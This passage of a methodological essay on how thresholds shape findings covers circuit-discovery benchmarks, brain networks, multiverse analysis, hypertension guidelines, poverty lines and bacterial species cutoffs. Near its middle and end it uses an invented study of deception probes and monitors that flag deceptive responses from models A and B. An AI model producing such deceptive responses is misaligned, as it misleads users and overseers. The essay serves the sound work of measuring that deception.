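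Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC over a range of thresholds and compared the results with circuits that researchers had found by hand. They treated the connections in the hand-found circuits as the true members and calculated an ROC curve and the area under it for each task. They caution that people probably included some unnecessary connections in those circuits and missed others. The area can also hide which parts of a circuit depend on the threshold. In a task about completing a sentence with the right name, some attention heads work against the correct answer, and ACDC recovered those only at very small thresholds.

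The choice of replacement activations could matter more than the threshold. On two toy models with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts. When it replaced them with zeros, it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, removed the threshold from the comparison by testing circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Let m be the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer to a slightly altered prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

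f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit has faithfulness 0 if it recovers none of the preference and 1 if it matches the full model. With k for the share of connections in circuit Cₖ, the benchmark has two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1

If removing harmful components raises faithfulness to 1.3, circuit performance ratio (CPR) goes up, but circuit-model distance (CMD) counts the extra 0.3 as an error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore recommends CPR for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including its undesirable parts.

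Averaging over sizes still involves a choice of weights. Mueller and colleagues use the trapezoidal rule to calculate the area from the ten sizes, which gives 40% of the weight to the circuit with half of the connections and 85% to circuits with at least a fifth of them. The four smallest sizes, up to 1% of the connections, together get 1.4%. Under this calculation, a circuit that recovered nothing at any size up to 50% would have a CMD of 0.75, which is consistent with the scores of 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits.

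Researchers usually want small circuits, and the CMD barely distinguishes between them. If one method needs 5% of the connections before it recovers anything and another recovers everything with 0.1%, their scores differ by only 0.03. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, five methods scored 0.02 or 0.03, so their ranking is little evidence of which finds the smallest faithful circuit. Publishing the faithfulness curve would let readers compare the methods at small sizes, as would computing the area on a logarithmic scale of size.

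The weights may also help explain a disagreement about EAP-IG, the attribution method for finding circuits. A version of EAP-IG had the best average scores in the benchmark, which did not include ACDC. But Bayat Makou and colleagues, who chose an ACDC threshold for each model, found that EAP-IG did much worse than ACDC at the same circuit sizes. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's. The benchmark and this study also used different tasks and measures, so the weights may be only part of the explanation.

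### Brain networks and the connection threshold

Neuroscientists have studied brain networks at many thresholds. They record activity in several regions of a person's brain, compute the correlation between each pair of regions, and count a pair as connected if its correlation exceeds the threshold. They then compare properties of the resulting networks between patients and healthy people.

In brain network studies, an absolute threshold, such as a correlation of 0.3, gives people with weaker correlations fewer connections, which by itself changes most network measures. Garrison, Scheinost and colleagues (2015), in *The (in)stability of functional brain network measures across thresholds*, found that even the direction of a difference between groups could depend on the absolute threshold. Measures were more stable with proportional thresholds, which keep the same percentage of each person's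 connections, starting with the strongest. But Adamovich, Zakharov and colleagues (2022), in *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters*, varied the proportional threshold in 146 recordings of electrical brain activity and found changes in network measures large enough that they might alter a study's conclusions.

Proportional thresholds can also bias a comparison at nearly every value. *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks* (van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues, 2017) examined brain scans of 48 people with schizophrenia and 44 healthy controls. The 68 brain regions form 2,278 pairs, and a 15% threshold keeps the strongest 342 or so. At this threshold, the patients' networks had higher global efficiency (p = 0.028), meaning that fewer steps separate two regions on average. Their clustering, the tendency of a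 region's neighbours to connect to each other, was somewhat lower (p = 0.052). Researchers commonly interpret this pattern as a more random network.

But the patients' correlations were also 4.8% weaker overall. If someone's correlations are weak, more of the weakest ones have to be included to reach 342 connections. Weak correlations are more likely to be noise, and random connections act as shortcuts that raise efficiency and lower clustering.

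To test this explanation, van den Heuvel and colleagues removed the four patients with the weakest overall connectivity and the four controls with the strongest. The differences in efficiency and clustering were no longer significant (p = 0.43 and 0.52). Removing the same number of people at random did not remove the difference in efficiency, so the smaller sample was not the reason.

Matching the groups isn't conclusive on its own, because if schizophrenia both weakens connectivity and reorganises the network, matching removes part of a real effect. Stronger evidence comes from 466 healthy people. Those with the weakest connectivity showed the same pattern as the patients when compared with those with the strongest. The pattern also appeared when van den Heuvel and colleagues split each person's scan in two and compared the half with weaker connectivity to the other half.

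A threshold sweep would not have revealed the problem, because overall connectivity had an influence at almost all thresholds from 35% to 1%. Averaging over thresholds doesn't remove such a bias either. *Altered Whole-Brain Functional Topological Organization and Cognitive Function*, a study of people with type 2 diabetes, computed each network measure at every proportional threshold from 5% to 50% in steps of 1% and took the area under the curve. If weak correlations bias a measure in the same direction at all 46 thresholds, they bias the area in that direction too.

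The top 0.1% of neurons in two language models could differ because one model can hardly do the task. That model's attribution scores may be mostly noise, but a quantile threshold will still select the same share of its neurons. The selected neurons will then look more scattered across the model, whether or not the two models organise the task differently. Researchers can check for this by comparing the overall strength of the scores as well as the selected sets.

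### Threshold-free cluster enhancement

Another method from brain imaging combines all thresholds into a new score for each item. Researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring points in the brain (voxels) where a test statistic exceeds a threshold, then test whether a cluster is larger than expected by chance. Smith and Nichols, in *Threshold-free cluster enhancement* (2009), call this initial threshold arbitrary and say its exact value can greatly affect the results.

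Their method considers every threshold h from zero up to the voxel's own statistic, hᵥ. At each one it finds the size e(h) of the cluster that contains the voxel, and then adds up

∫ e(h)^E × h^H dh, with h running from 0 to hᵥ

A voxel scores highly if its own statistic is high or if it belongs to a large cluster. To decide which scores are significant, researchers shuffle the data many times and record the highest score from each shuffle.

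A broad, weak area might have 100 voxels that all have a statistic of 2, and a sharp peak might have 4 voxels with a statistic of 4. An initial threshold of 1.9 gives clusters of 100 and 4 voxels, while a threshold of 2.1 leaves only the smaller one. The voxel scores don't depend on this choice. With the usual values of E = 0.5 and H = 2, each voxel in the broad area scores √100 × 2³/3 = 26.7 and each voxel in the peak scores √4 × 4³/3 = 42.7.

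The method removes the initial threshold but still requires other choices. Changing E from 0.5 to 1 gives the broad area a score of 267 and the peak a score of 85, so the broad area now ranks higher. The analyst must also decide which voxels count as neighbours and how finely to space the thresholds in the calculation. These parameters are less of a problem if everyone uses the same values and nobody adjusts them to the data. The significance test remains valid for any E and H fixed in advance, but the choice affects which kinds of signal it can detect.

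### Varying several choices at once

The threshold is usually one of several choices that researchers could reasonably have made differently. In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed in 2016, researchers list the defensible options for each choice and run the analysis with every combination. Five thresholds, three layers for the probe, two judge models and four sets of prompts give 120 combinations, or specifications. A specification curve, from Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, sorts the estimates by size and shows below each one which options produced it.

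Varying the threshold together with other analysis choices can reveal interactions that varying the threshold alone would miss. In Conmy and colleagues' toy models, the threshold made no difference with one method of replacing activations but could matter with the other. Someone who varied only the threshold would have called the result robust or fragile depending on which method they used.

The specifications use the same data, so a chance pattern in the sample can make many of them significant together. A high share of significant specifications is therefore not proof of an effect. Suppose there is no effect and the test statistics of any two specifications correlate at 0.9. On average, 5% of specifications will be significant, but in about 4% of datasets, more than half of them will be. If the 120 tests were independent, this would practically never happen.

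The share of significant specifications also depends on how the researchers divide up the options. Suppose all 60 specifications with one judge are significant and none of the 60 with the other judge are. Adding a third judge almost identical to the second lowers the share from 50% to 33% but adds little information. Reporting that the finding depends on the judge would be more informative than reporting the share.

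Simonsohn and colleagues instead test the results from all specifications together. To compare two groups, researchers shuffle the group labels many times, rerun every specification after each shuffle, and compare the median estimate from the real data with the medians from the shuffled data. Shuffling preserves the correlations between specifications, so the test accounts for them.

Even with a valid test of the curve, researchers must still decide which options to include in it. Del Giudice and Gangestad argued in 2021 that researchers should combine only options they have reason to consider equivalent. Including a judge known to be less accurate dilutes the estimates and makes a real effect look fragile. A large multiverse can therefore make researchers too doubtful of an effect, as well as too confident in it.

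### The dispute over keeping the score continuous

Many statisticians would avoid the problem by never cutting the score. Cohen calculated the cost of doing so in 1983. If a normally distributed score has a linear relation with some outcome, replacing the score with membership multiplies the correlation by

φ(t) / √(S(t) × (1 − S(t)))

where φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at the threshold. For a median split, this is 0.80. A correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.24, and the number of items needed to detect it with 80% probability rises from about 85 to about 135. The square of the multiplier gives roughly the share of the data that the cut preserves.

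| Category | Correlation multiplied by | Share of data preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 64% |
| Top 10% | 0.58 | 34% |
| Top 1% | 0.27 | 7% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.11 | 1% |

Splitting at the median loses the least information, but categories in AI research are often much smaller than half the sample. To detect a weak linear relation, researchers who compare the top 1% of neurons with the rest would need about 14 times as many neurons as researchers who use the scores themselves.

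Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei added other objections in 2006. A cut treats items just above and just below the threshold as different, and all items on the same side as alike. Using a cut also makes it harder to rule out other explanations. If longer responses get higher deception scores, adjusting for whether a response is "long" or "short" removes only part of the effect of length, because lengths still vary within each group. Royston and colleagues recommend keeping predictors continuous and fitting a curve if the relation isn't a straight line.

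The main argument for using a threshold is that decisions about whether to act are yes-or-no, such as whether a monitor raises an alarm or a developer releases a model. This justifies a threshold for the decision, but researchers can still use the full scores to study what deception correlates with, and set the threshold only at the end.

There are also two arguments for using a cut in the analysis itself. If the items really form two separate groups, differences within a group may be only noise, so group membership can carry nearly all the information in the score. A cut can also capture rare, severe cases that an average hides. Suppose a judge grades answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. One model gets 94 on every answer, and another gets 95 on 99% of answers and 0 on the rest. The second model has a slightly higher average, 94.05, even though it gives disastrous answers 1% of the time and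 the first never does. Reporting the lowest percentiles would also help, though a percentile is itself a cut.

### Ranges of activation instead of whole neurons

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, keep more of the score's information while still assigning categories. Researchers usually label a whole neuron with a concept if its activation on that concept is high enough, but the same neuron often responds to several concepts. Haider and colleagues label ranges of its activation instead. With mean μ and standard deviation σ for a neuron's activations on texts about a concept, the range is

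μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

About 98.8% of a normal distribution lies within these limits. Haider and colleagues report that activations for each concept are close to normally distributed, and that the distributions for different concepts have limited overlap in the neurons most active for those concepts.

They tested this by setting the activations of selected neurons to zero, either always or only when the activations fell within the range for the target concept. A useful intervention should stop the model from recognising the target concept without making it worse at recognising others. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for classifying news articles (AG-News) and encyclopedia articles (DBPedia) by topic.

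| Model and dataset | Target topic, whole neurons | Target topic, ranges | Other topics, whole neurons | Other topics, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Ranges did almost the same damage to the target and less to the other topics. Interfering less should reduce the damage to both, so the small difference on the target is good evidence that the ranges are selective. But they are not very selective in Llama, where accuracy on other topics still fell by 48 and 66 points. The width of the range may be part of the reason, because if two concepts' activations have equal spread and means two standard deviations apart, 69% of the activations on one lie within the range for the other.

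This method has more thresholds than the one it replaces, since each range has two ends and researchers still choose how many neurons to alter (here half of those in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama). Haider and colleagues varied the width of the ranges and found that damage to the target levelled off at 2.4 to 2.7 standard deviations, while damage to other concepts kept growing, which supports the choice of 2.5. The results also depended less on the number of neurons altered than with the older method. In GPT-2, accuracy collapsed when more than half of the neurons were zeroed completely, but declined smoothly when neurons were altered only within their ranges.

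### What a report should contain

The table shows what a report could contain for an invented study of deception in models A and B from the start of this section.

| What to report | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Items and score | 10,000 responses per model to the same prompts; output of a linear probe, in standard deviations from model A's mean |
| Threshold and reason | 2.0, an absolute value recorded in advance and based on separate pilot data |
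| Distribution near the threshold | one peak per model and no gap; raising the threshold to 2.2 removes 39% of A's members and 28% of B's |
| Main result | 228 members for A and 453 for B, a ratio of 2.0 (95% interval 1.7 to 2.3) |
| Sweep | 1.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1, fixed in advance; the ratio rises from 1.4 to 3.0, and the curves cross at 0.67 |
| Noise | scores of paraphrased responses correlate at 0.95 with the originals; 30% of A's members and 26% of B's drop out |
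| Errors among members | two readers, unaware of the model and score, find 101 of A's 228 members deceptive and 140 of B's 453 |
| Errors among non-members | the same readers find 3 deceptive responses in a random 500 from A and 2 in a random 500 from B |
| Other choices | 66 specifications (11 thresholds, 3 layers, 2 sets of prompts); B has more members in 60, and the other 6 all use the earliest layer |
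| Test of the specification curve | 4 of 1,000 shuffles of the model labels give a median ratio as far from 1 |
| Data | all scores and labels, so that readers can apply other thresholds |

Model B has twice as many responses above the threshold as model A, but only 39% more responses that readers confirmed as deceptive. The false positive rate is about 1.3% for A and 3.2% for B, so the threshold isn't equally strict for the two models.

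The samples of non-members are too small to compare the total amount of deception. Based on the 3 cases in 500, the probe missed between 12 and 170 deceptive responses from model A. Based on the 2 cases from model B, it missed between 5 and 137. An abstract could accurately report that model B has 1.4 to 3.0 times as many responses above the threshold as model A, for thresholds between 1.5 and 2.5, and that readers confirmed 140 deceptive responses above 2.0 from model B and 101 from model A. The data would not support a claim that model B is twice as deceptive.

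## What happened when medicine, poverty statistics and microbiology set or moved a threshold

Doctors, economists and microbiologists also define categories by setting a threshold on a score, and they have studied what happened when someone moved it. In medicine and in poverty statistics, a single decision to move the threshold put millions more people into a category. Microbiologists still dispute whether their threshold marks a real boundary.

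### Blood pressure

A blood pressure reading gives the systolic pressure, as the heart beats, and the diastolic pressure, between beats, both in millimetres of mercury. JNC7, a US guideline from 2003, defined hypertension as a systolic pressure of at least 140 or a diastolic pressure of at least 90. In November 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered these thresholds to 130 and 80.

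The distribution of blood pressure had no gap that favoured either threshold. In the 1950s, the British physicians Robert Platt and George Pickering disputed whether people with hypertension form a separate group, and Pickering's view that blood pressure is a continuum prevailed. The case for the lower threshold relied instead on evidence that treatment helps. In the SPRINT trial of about 9,400 people at raised cardiovascular risk, doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 in one group and below 140 in the other. The first group had about 25% fewer heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events.

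Muntner and colleagues applied both guidelines to the same national survey of US adults from 2011 to 2014. The table shows their results, from *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*.

| Share of US adults | JNC7 | 2017 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Have hypertension | 31.9% | 45.6% |
| Should take drugs for it | 34.3% | 36.2% |
| Are above the treatment goal, among those taking drugs | 39.0% | 53.4% |

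The share of people counted as hypertensive rose by 13.7 percentage points, but the share advised to take drugs rose by only 1.9, because the 2017 guideline uses a second score for people between the old and new thresholds. It advises drugs mainly for those who already have cardiovascular disease or a related condition, or whose estimated ten-year risk of developing it is at least 10%. JNC7 already advised drugs at 130/80 for people with diabetes or kidney disease, so it recommended them for more people than it counted as hypertensive. If nobody lost a recommendation, the 13.7 points consist of 2.4 points already advised to take drugs, 1.9 newly advised to, and 9.4 counted as hypertensive but not advised to take them.

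The guideline also lowered the treatment goal, which affected people who had been diagnosed long before. The share of treated patients above their goal rose by 14.4 percentage points without any change in their blood pressure. According to the American Medical Association, the guideline recommended that 57.8 million adults start or intensify drug treatment, and newly recommended lifestyle changes alone for another 50.5 million. Counting only new drug recommendations would miss most of these effects.

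The size of the increase also depends on the old rule used for comparison. A study by Bundy and colleagues, reported by AJMC, estimated that up to 31 million more people would have hypertension and 11 million more would need drugs. Muntner and colleagues' 1.9 points correspond to only about 4 million people. The baseline may explain the difference. In 2014 an expert panel had raised the systolic threshold for drug treatment to 150 for most people aged 60 and over, so the 2017 guideline adds more patients when compared with that advice.

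The same threshold change raises prevalence by different amounts in different populations. In South Korea, the prevalence of hypertension rose from 30.4% to 49.2%, a relative increase of 62%, compared with 43% in the United States. *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that the increase was larger among men and younger people. Among people aged 45 to 75, NEJM Journal Watch gives increases of 27% in the United States and 45% in China. A country can't estimate its increase from another country's data, because the increase depends on how many of its own people are between the two thresholds.

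Measurement noise can affect an individual patient's diagnosis as much as the guideline does. Suppose someone's systolic pressure averages 126 but varies between visits with a standard deviation of 8. A reading from a single visit has a 31% chance of exceeding 130, and the average of four visits has a 16% chance. Doctors therefore repeat the measurement before making a diagnosis.

### The overdiagnosis argument

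Critics described much of the increase as overdiagnosis, giving people a diagnosis that does them no good. The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the 2017 guideline. Bell, Doust and Glasziou argued in 2018 that most of the newly diagnosed would get no cardiovascular benefit from drugs, and that the diagnosis could cause anxiety and unnecessary treatment.

Defenders reply that the guideline doesn't advise drugs for most of these people, about 69% on Muntner and colleagues' figures. Defenders add that people with a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 have more heart attacks and strokes than people below 120, so a diagnosis may persuade them to change their diet or exercise habits before they need drugs.

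Differences in overall risk explain part of the disagreement. Suppose drugs lower the risk of a cardiovascular event by 25%, as the stricter target did in SPRINT. They would prevent five events among 100 people with a ten-year risk of 20%, but only half an event among 100 people with a risk of 2%, and side effects may be just as common in both groups. Everyone in both groups could have a blood pressure of 134/78. SPRINT didn't enrol low-risk people, so the estimate for them is uncertain. The calculation supports the critics' objection to drugs for low-risk people, but it doesn't settle whether the diagnosis helps them in other ways.

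Europe has separated the diagnosis of hypertension from the decision to treat. In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology kept 140/90 as the threshold for hypertension and introduced a category of "elevated" blood pressure below it. It recommends drugs for people in this category if their cardiovascular risk is high and their blood pressure is still at least 130/80 after three months of lifestyle changes. A high-risk patient at 134/78 therefore has hypertension in the United States but not in Europe, yet may well get the same drugs in both places, so treatment depends less than diagnosis on where the threshold for hypertension is set.

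The 2025 US guideline kept the 130/80 threshold but switched to a new risk calculator, PREVENT, and lowered the cutoff for ten-year risk from 10% to 7.5%. PREVENT usually gives lower estimates than the old calculator, so the lower cutoff doesn't necessarily include more people. More importantly, the guideline now recommends drugs even for low-risk people if their blood pressure stays at or above 130/80 after three to six months of lifestyle changes. This weakens the reply that the diagnosis seldom leads to drugs.

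*Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA hypertension guidelines on antihypertensive prescribing* reports that in 2021 to 2023, after the guidelines had lowered the threshold, nearly half of US adults met the definition of hypertension, and fewer than half achieved adequate control. Comparing that control rate with one from before 2017 would be misleading unless both used the same treatment goal.

### Extreme poverty

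The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than a certain amount per day, called the international poverty line. The line is set in international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices between countries. In June 2025, the Bank raised it from $2.15 at 2017 prices to $3.00 at 2021 prices. According to its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), this and other revisions raised the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million.

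The World Bank set its international poverty line by converting the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into international dollars and taking the median, which was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04. It then rounded this to $3.00. Estimates for 2024 in Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) imply that each cent between $2.38 and $3.00 adds an average of about 4.5 million people to the number counted as poor. At that rate, rounding down by four cents removed about 18 million people.

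The price data, the household surveys and the national poverty lines all changed at once. US prices rose by about 11% between 2017 and 2021, so a line of $2.38 would have kept the old line's purchasing power. This makes it possible to partly separate the effects of the three changes.

| Data and line | Extremely poor in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Old data, $2.15 | about 692 million |
| New data, $2.38 | about 540 million |
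| New data, $3.00 | 817 million |

The new price and survey data lowered the count by about 150 million, and the real rise in the line added about 277 million, so the net increase was only 125 million. The size of each effect depends on which change is applied first, because the new data would move a different number of people across a line of $3.00 than across one of $2.38.

Our World in Data says that prices and surveys both raised estimated incomes among the poorest, but doesn't separate their effects. India was especially important. Its older surveys asked households what they had consumed in the past 30 days. The new one records more consumption because it asks about perishable food over 7 days and some rare purchases over a year. The number of extremely poor people in South Asia fell by 45 million, despite the higher line. It rose in every other region, with the largest increase, 111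 million, in Sub-Saharan Africa.

Most of the rise in the international poverty line came from higher national poverty lines rather than prices, according to a post on the World Bank's Data Blog (2025). Several low-income countries had improved their surveys, recorded higher consumption, and raised their national lines to match. In those countries, the score (measured consumption) and the threshold rose together, but the international line also applies to countries whose surveys had not changed.

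ProPakistani's *44.7% Pakistanis Living Below Poverty Line* (2025) reports that extreme poverty in Pakistan rose from 4.9% at the old poverty line to 16.5% at the new one. Both estimates use the same 2018/19 household survey, and an official quoted by the news agency APP said the change did not reflect a fall in living standards. The World Bank itself advises using national lines to study poverty within one country or decide who should receive help.

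A higher threshold doesn't always give a larger count if the scores change too. The World Bank also publishes a line for lower-middle-income countries, which it raised from $3.65 to $4.20. Its count of people below that line in 2022 fell by 180 million, mostly because of the new Indian data. The line for upper-middle-income countries rose from $6.85 to $8.30, and the count of people below it increased by 258 million.

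### Whether the trend in poverty changed

The World Bank recalculated its estimates back to 1990, so the new figures for each year use the same poverty line. The revision raised the estimate for 2022 from 9.0% to 10.5%, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that poverty had risen.

Extreme poverty still declines in the revised data, by more than before in percentage points and in number of people, but by almost the same proportion. The revision raised the poverty rate by 6 percentage points for 1990 and by 1.5 for 2022, so the fall between them grew by 4.5 points. It also raised the estimated number of people who escaped extreme poverty over the period from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion. Adding these estimates to the 2022 counts gives about 2.0 billion poor people in 1990 by the old method and 2.3 billion by the new one. The number of poor people therefore fell by 65% in the old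 data and 64% in the new.

The conclusion that poverty fell is less secure at a much higher line. Between 1990 and 2022, the number of people below the $3.00 line fell sharply, but the number below the $8.30 line rose slightly, from about 3.7 billion to about 3.8 billion. The share below $8.30 still fell from about 70% to 48%, because the world's population grew from about 5.3 billion to 8 billion. A dominance test on the shares could check whether poverty fell at every line in between.

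Moving the poverty line affects conclusions about targets more than it affects the direction of the trend. The World Bank still aims to reduce extreme poverty below 3% by 2030, although the category now includes people with higher real incomes than before, and it projects a rate of 9% for that year. Our World in Data says the revision "shifted the goalposts", but adds that the world was already on course to miss the goal of ending extreme poverty, and welcomes a higher minimum standard in principle. The World Bank replies that it applied the same method as before to better data. Both points are fair, since a consistent method can still produce a less consistent target. The World Bank still publishes estimates in 2017 prices and lets users set their own line, so anyone can check a result against the old threshold.

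### The 97% rule for bacterial species

Microbiologists compare DNA to sort bacteria into species, because bacteria don't fit the definition of a species as a group that interbreeds. An early method, DNA–DNA hybridisation, measured how strongly the DNA of two strains bound together. Strains with a value of at least 70% counted as the same species. The test was slow, so researchers looked for a substitute in the 16S rRNA gene, which all bacteria have.

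In 1994, Stackebrandt and Goebel recommended a threshold of 97% similarity in this gene. Meier-Kolthoff (2013) explains that the threshold was meant to save work. If two strains were less than 97% similar, researchers could call them different species without running the hybridisation test, but above 97% they still had to run it.

Researchers later used the 97% threshold to confirm that sequences came from the same species, although it was only reasonable for ruling this out. They grouped sequences with at least 97% similarity into clusters called operational taxonomic units (OTUs) and often interpreted each cluster as a species. *Finding a New Role for 16S rRNA Gene Sequencing in Microbiome Research* calls this an "inversion fallacy" and notes that strains above 97% similarity frequently have hybridisation values far below 70%.

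Edgar reassessed the rule in a 2018 paper. He used five algorithms to cluster high-quality sequences from bacteria of known species, and looked for the threshold at which the clusters best matched the species. The best threshold was about 99% for the whole gene and about 100% for V4, a short region that many studies sequence. *97% OTU threshold is too low*, Edgar's summary of the work, adds that two sequences with exactly 97% similarity almost never come from the same species.

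The choice of similarity threshold affects estimates of bacterial diversity. *Status of the Archaeal and Bacterial Census* sorted 1.4 million nearly complete bacterial sequences into operational taxonomic units (OTUs) at several thresholds. It found 108,950 OTUs at 97% similarity and 217,645 when it grouped only identical sequences.

In *Pre-print Review of 97% Identity Threshold Manuscript*, Schloss (2017) objected to using named species as the true categories. Taxonomists have finely divided some groups, such as the relatives of the anthrax bacterium, and combined others that vary much more, and most bacteria have no species name. Edgar replied in *Rebuttal to Dr. P. Schloss's comments on OTU identity* that taxonomy at least provides a standard independent of the sequences, whereas Schloss's own measure of clustering quality assumes the 97% threshold.

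Schloss's other objection is harder to answer because it applies to any threshold. A bacterium can have several differing copies of the 16S gene, so a strict threshold can split one organism into several OTUs, but a loose threshold can combine several species in one. Schloss gives the example of two common skin bacteria, *Staphylococcus aureus* and *Staphylococcus epidermidis*, for which no threshold puts each species in its own OTU. Each has five copies of the gene, and in the V4 region four of the five are identical between the two species. A 97% threshold puts all the copies in one OTU, and a 100% threshold gives three OTUs, the largest of which still contains both species.

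Schloss (2021), in *Amplicon Sequence Variants Artificially Split Bacterial Genomes into Separate Clusters*, measured this splitting in 20,427 genomes. For genomes with seven copies of the 16S rRNA gene, keeping all the full-length copies in one operational taxonomic unit (OTU) with 95% confidence required an identity threshold of about 94.75%. Edgar's best threshold for separating species was about 99%. Lowering the threshold therefore splits fewer genomes but merges more species, and only a better similarity score would solve both problems.

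Some researchers have abandoned the similarity threshold. Callahan, McMurdie and Holmes (2017), in *Exact sequence variants should replace operational taxonomic units in marker-gene data analysis*, propose treating each distinct sequence as its own unit, which keeps labels consistent and makes results from different studies easier to combine. These units don't correspond to species. *16S rRNA phylogeny and clustering is not a reliable proxy* found 14,239 distinct sequences in the genus *Streptomyces*, about 22 for each of the roughly 650 recognised species.

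Other microbiologists now give ranges instead of a single threshold. *Setting new boundaries of 16S rRNA gene identity for prokaryotic taxonomy* (Hackmann, 2025) compared the reference strains of nearly all validly named species. In 90% of cases, the lowest similarity between sequences was 97.2% to 100% within a species and 90.1% to 99.0% within a genus, so a value of 98% is consistent with either.

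### The 95% rule and the search for a natural gap

Whole genomes provide a more detailed score, the average nucleotide identity (ANI), which is the average similarity of the DNA that two genomes share. The 95% ANI threshold was first chosen to match an earlier convention, since the old hybridisation threshold of 70% corresponds to an ANI of about 95%. Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues (2018) argued in *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries* that it also marks a natural boundary between species.

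A comparison of about 90,000 genomes with each other produced 8 billion values of average nucleotide identity (ANI). Only 0.2% of these values were between 83% and 95%, with a peak on either side of that range. Among genomes with species names, 98.5% of same-species pairs had an ANI of at least 95%, and 93.1% of the pairs above 95% had the same species name. Most of the exceptions were pairs of *Escherichia coli* and *Shigella*, which are genetically very close. The gap also appeared in the sets of genomes available at different dates over ten years.

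Murray, Gao and Wu (2021), in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species*, replied that biased sampling could produce the same pattern. They simulated 3,000 genomes with continuous diversity and no species boundary. Only 0.11% of the pairs were between 83% and 95%, a smaller share than in the real data, because most pairs in any large collection are only distantly related. The simulated data had no peak of close relatives until they gave 30 of the 3,000 genomes two very close relatives each.

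Real collections contain many such relatives, because laboratories repeatedly sequence the bacteria that cause disease. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of genomes, which makes the imbalance worse. Jain and colleagues had more than 5,000 genomes of *E. coli* and compared each pair in both directions, so this species alone contributed about 25 million comparisons, more than the 17 million in the gap.

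To reduce the bias, Murray and colleagues selected the two least similar genomes from each of 397 species, which flattened the peak of close relatives. They also tested the 95% rule on 3,000 genomes chosen to represent the available diversity, comparing each with its closest match in a larger collection. In this test, 73.4% of same-species matches met the 95% threshold, and 83.3% of the matches that met it were between genomes of the same species.

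Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021), the original team, objected in *Reply to* that selecting the two least similar members of a species is biased too, because it favours misnamed genomes and rare outliers and ignores how common each type is. This is a good objection, because the test would give the same result for a species with a thousand near-identical members and one outlier as for a species whose members were spread evenly. But the figure of 0.2% still isn't evidence of a boundary, because the simulation reproduced it without one.

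Better evidence comes from sequencing all the DNA in a sample of seawater or soil, which doesn't require growing bacteria in a laboratory. Researchers then compare the DNA fragments with a reference genome. If intermediate types were common, many fragments would be 85% to 95% similar to the reference. Rodriguez-R and colleagues report that such fragments are usually scarce. They also say that 95% was never meant as a hard cutoff. The boundary is at around 90% to 92% for some marine groups, while strains of the anthrax bacterium are all more than 99% similar. They therefore claim that most species have a gap, often near 95%, which is a weaker claim than the one Murray and colleagues attacked.

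Rates of gene exchange also support a boundary. Olm and colleagues (2020), in *Consistent Metagenome-Derived Metrics Verify and Delineate Bacterial Species Boundaries*, estimated how often bacteria exchange genes in three natural environments. In all three, the rate fell to nearly zero at an ANI of about 95%. This suggests a mechanism for the boundary, because gene exchange within a group would keep its members similar. But detecting gene exchange also relies on comparing DNA, so the two measurements are not fully independent.

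Populations that are distinct in each place could still form a continuum if they differ gradually from place to place, as some marine studies suggested. *Geographic population structure and distinct intra-population dynamics of globally abundant freshwater bacteria* combined samples from distant lakes and still found separate species at continental and global scales. It does not settle whether freshwater bacteria differ from marine bacteria in this way.

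Even a real gap in ANI values doesn't show that the groups it separates are species. *An ANI gap within bacterial species* found another gap, from 99.2% to 99.8%, within groups already classed as single species. That range contained 235,527 pairs of genomes, about a third of the 642,000 expected if values above 96% were spread evenly. An even spread is a weak baseline, and repeated sequencing of the same outbreaks could exaggerate the gap by adding pairs above 99.8%. Even if both gaps are real, researchers still have to decide which one should define a species.

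The exact threshold affects how some important bacteria are classified. *Major genetic discontinuity and novel toxigenic species in Clostridioides difficile taxonomy* compared the main groups of a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Four groups had an ANI of at least 97.1% with the reference strain, two others had about 91% and 94%, and a seventh ranged from 95.9% to 96.2%. All strains in the seventh group belong to the species at a threshold of 95%, but only some do at 96%, the value used by the US database NCBI.

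### Matching the check to the purpose

Anyone who moves a threshold that guides action should check how the change affects the cases between the old value and the new one. The benefits of treating severe hypertension are weak evidence for treating someone at 134/78. Likewise, an operator who lowers a deception monitor's threshold should check whether the extra alarms catch enough deception to justify the work of reading them.

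To measure a trend, researchers should recalculate the whole series with the same score and threshold. A developer who replaces a deception probe between two versions of a model needs to run the new probe on the old version too. This requires keeping the old model or its activations, because stored scores aren't enough.

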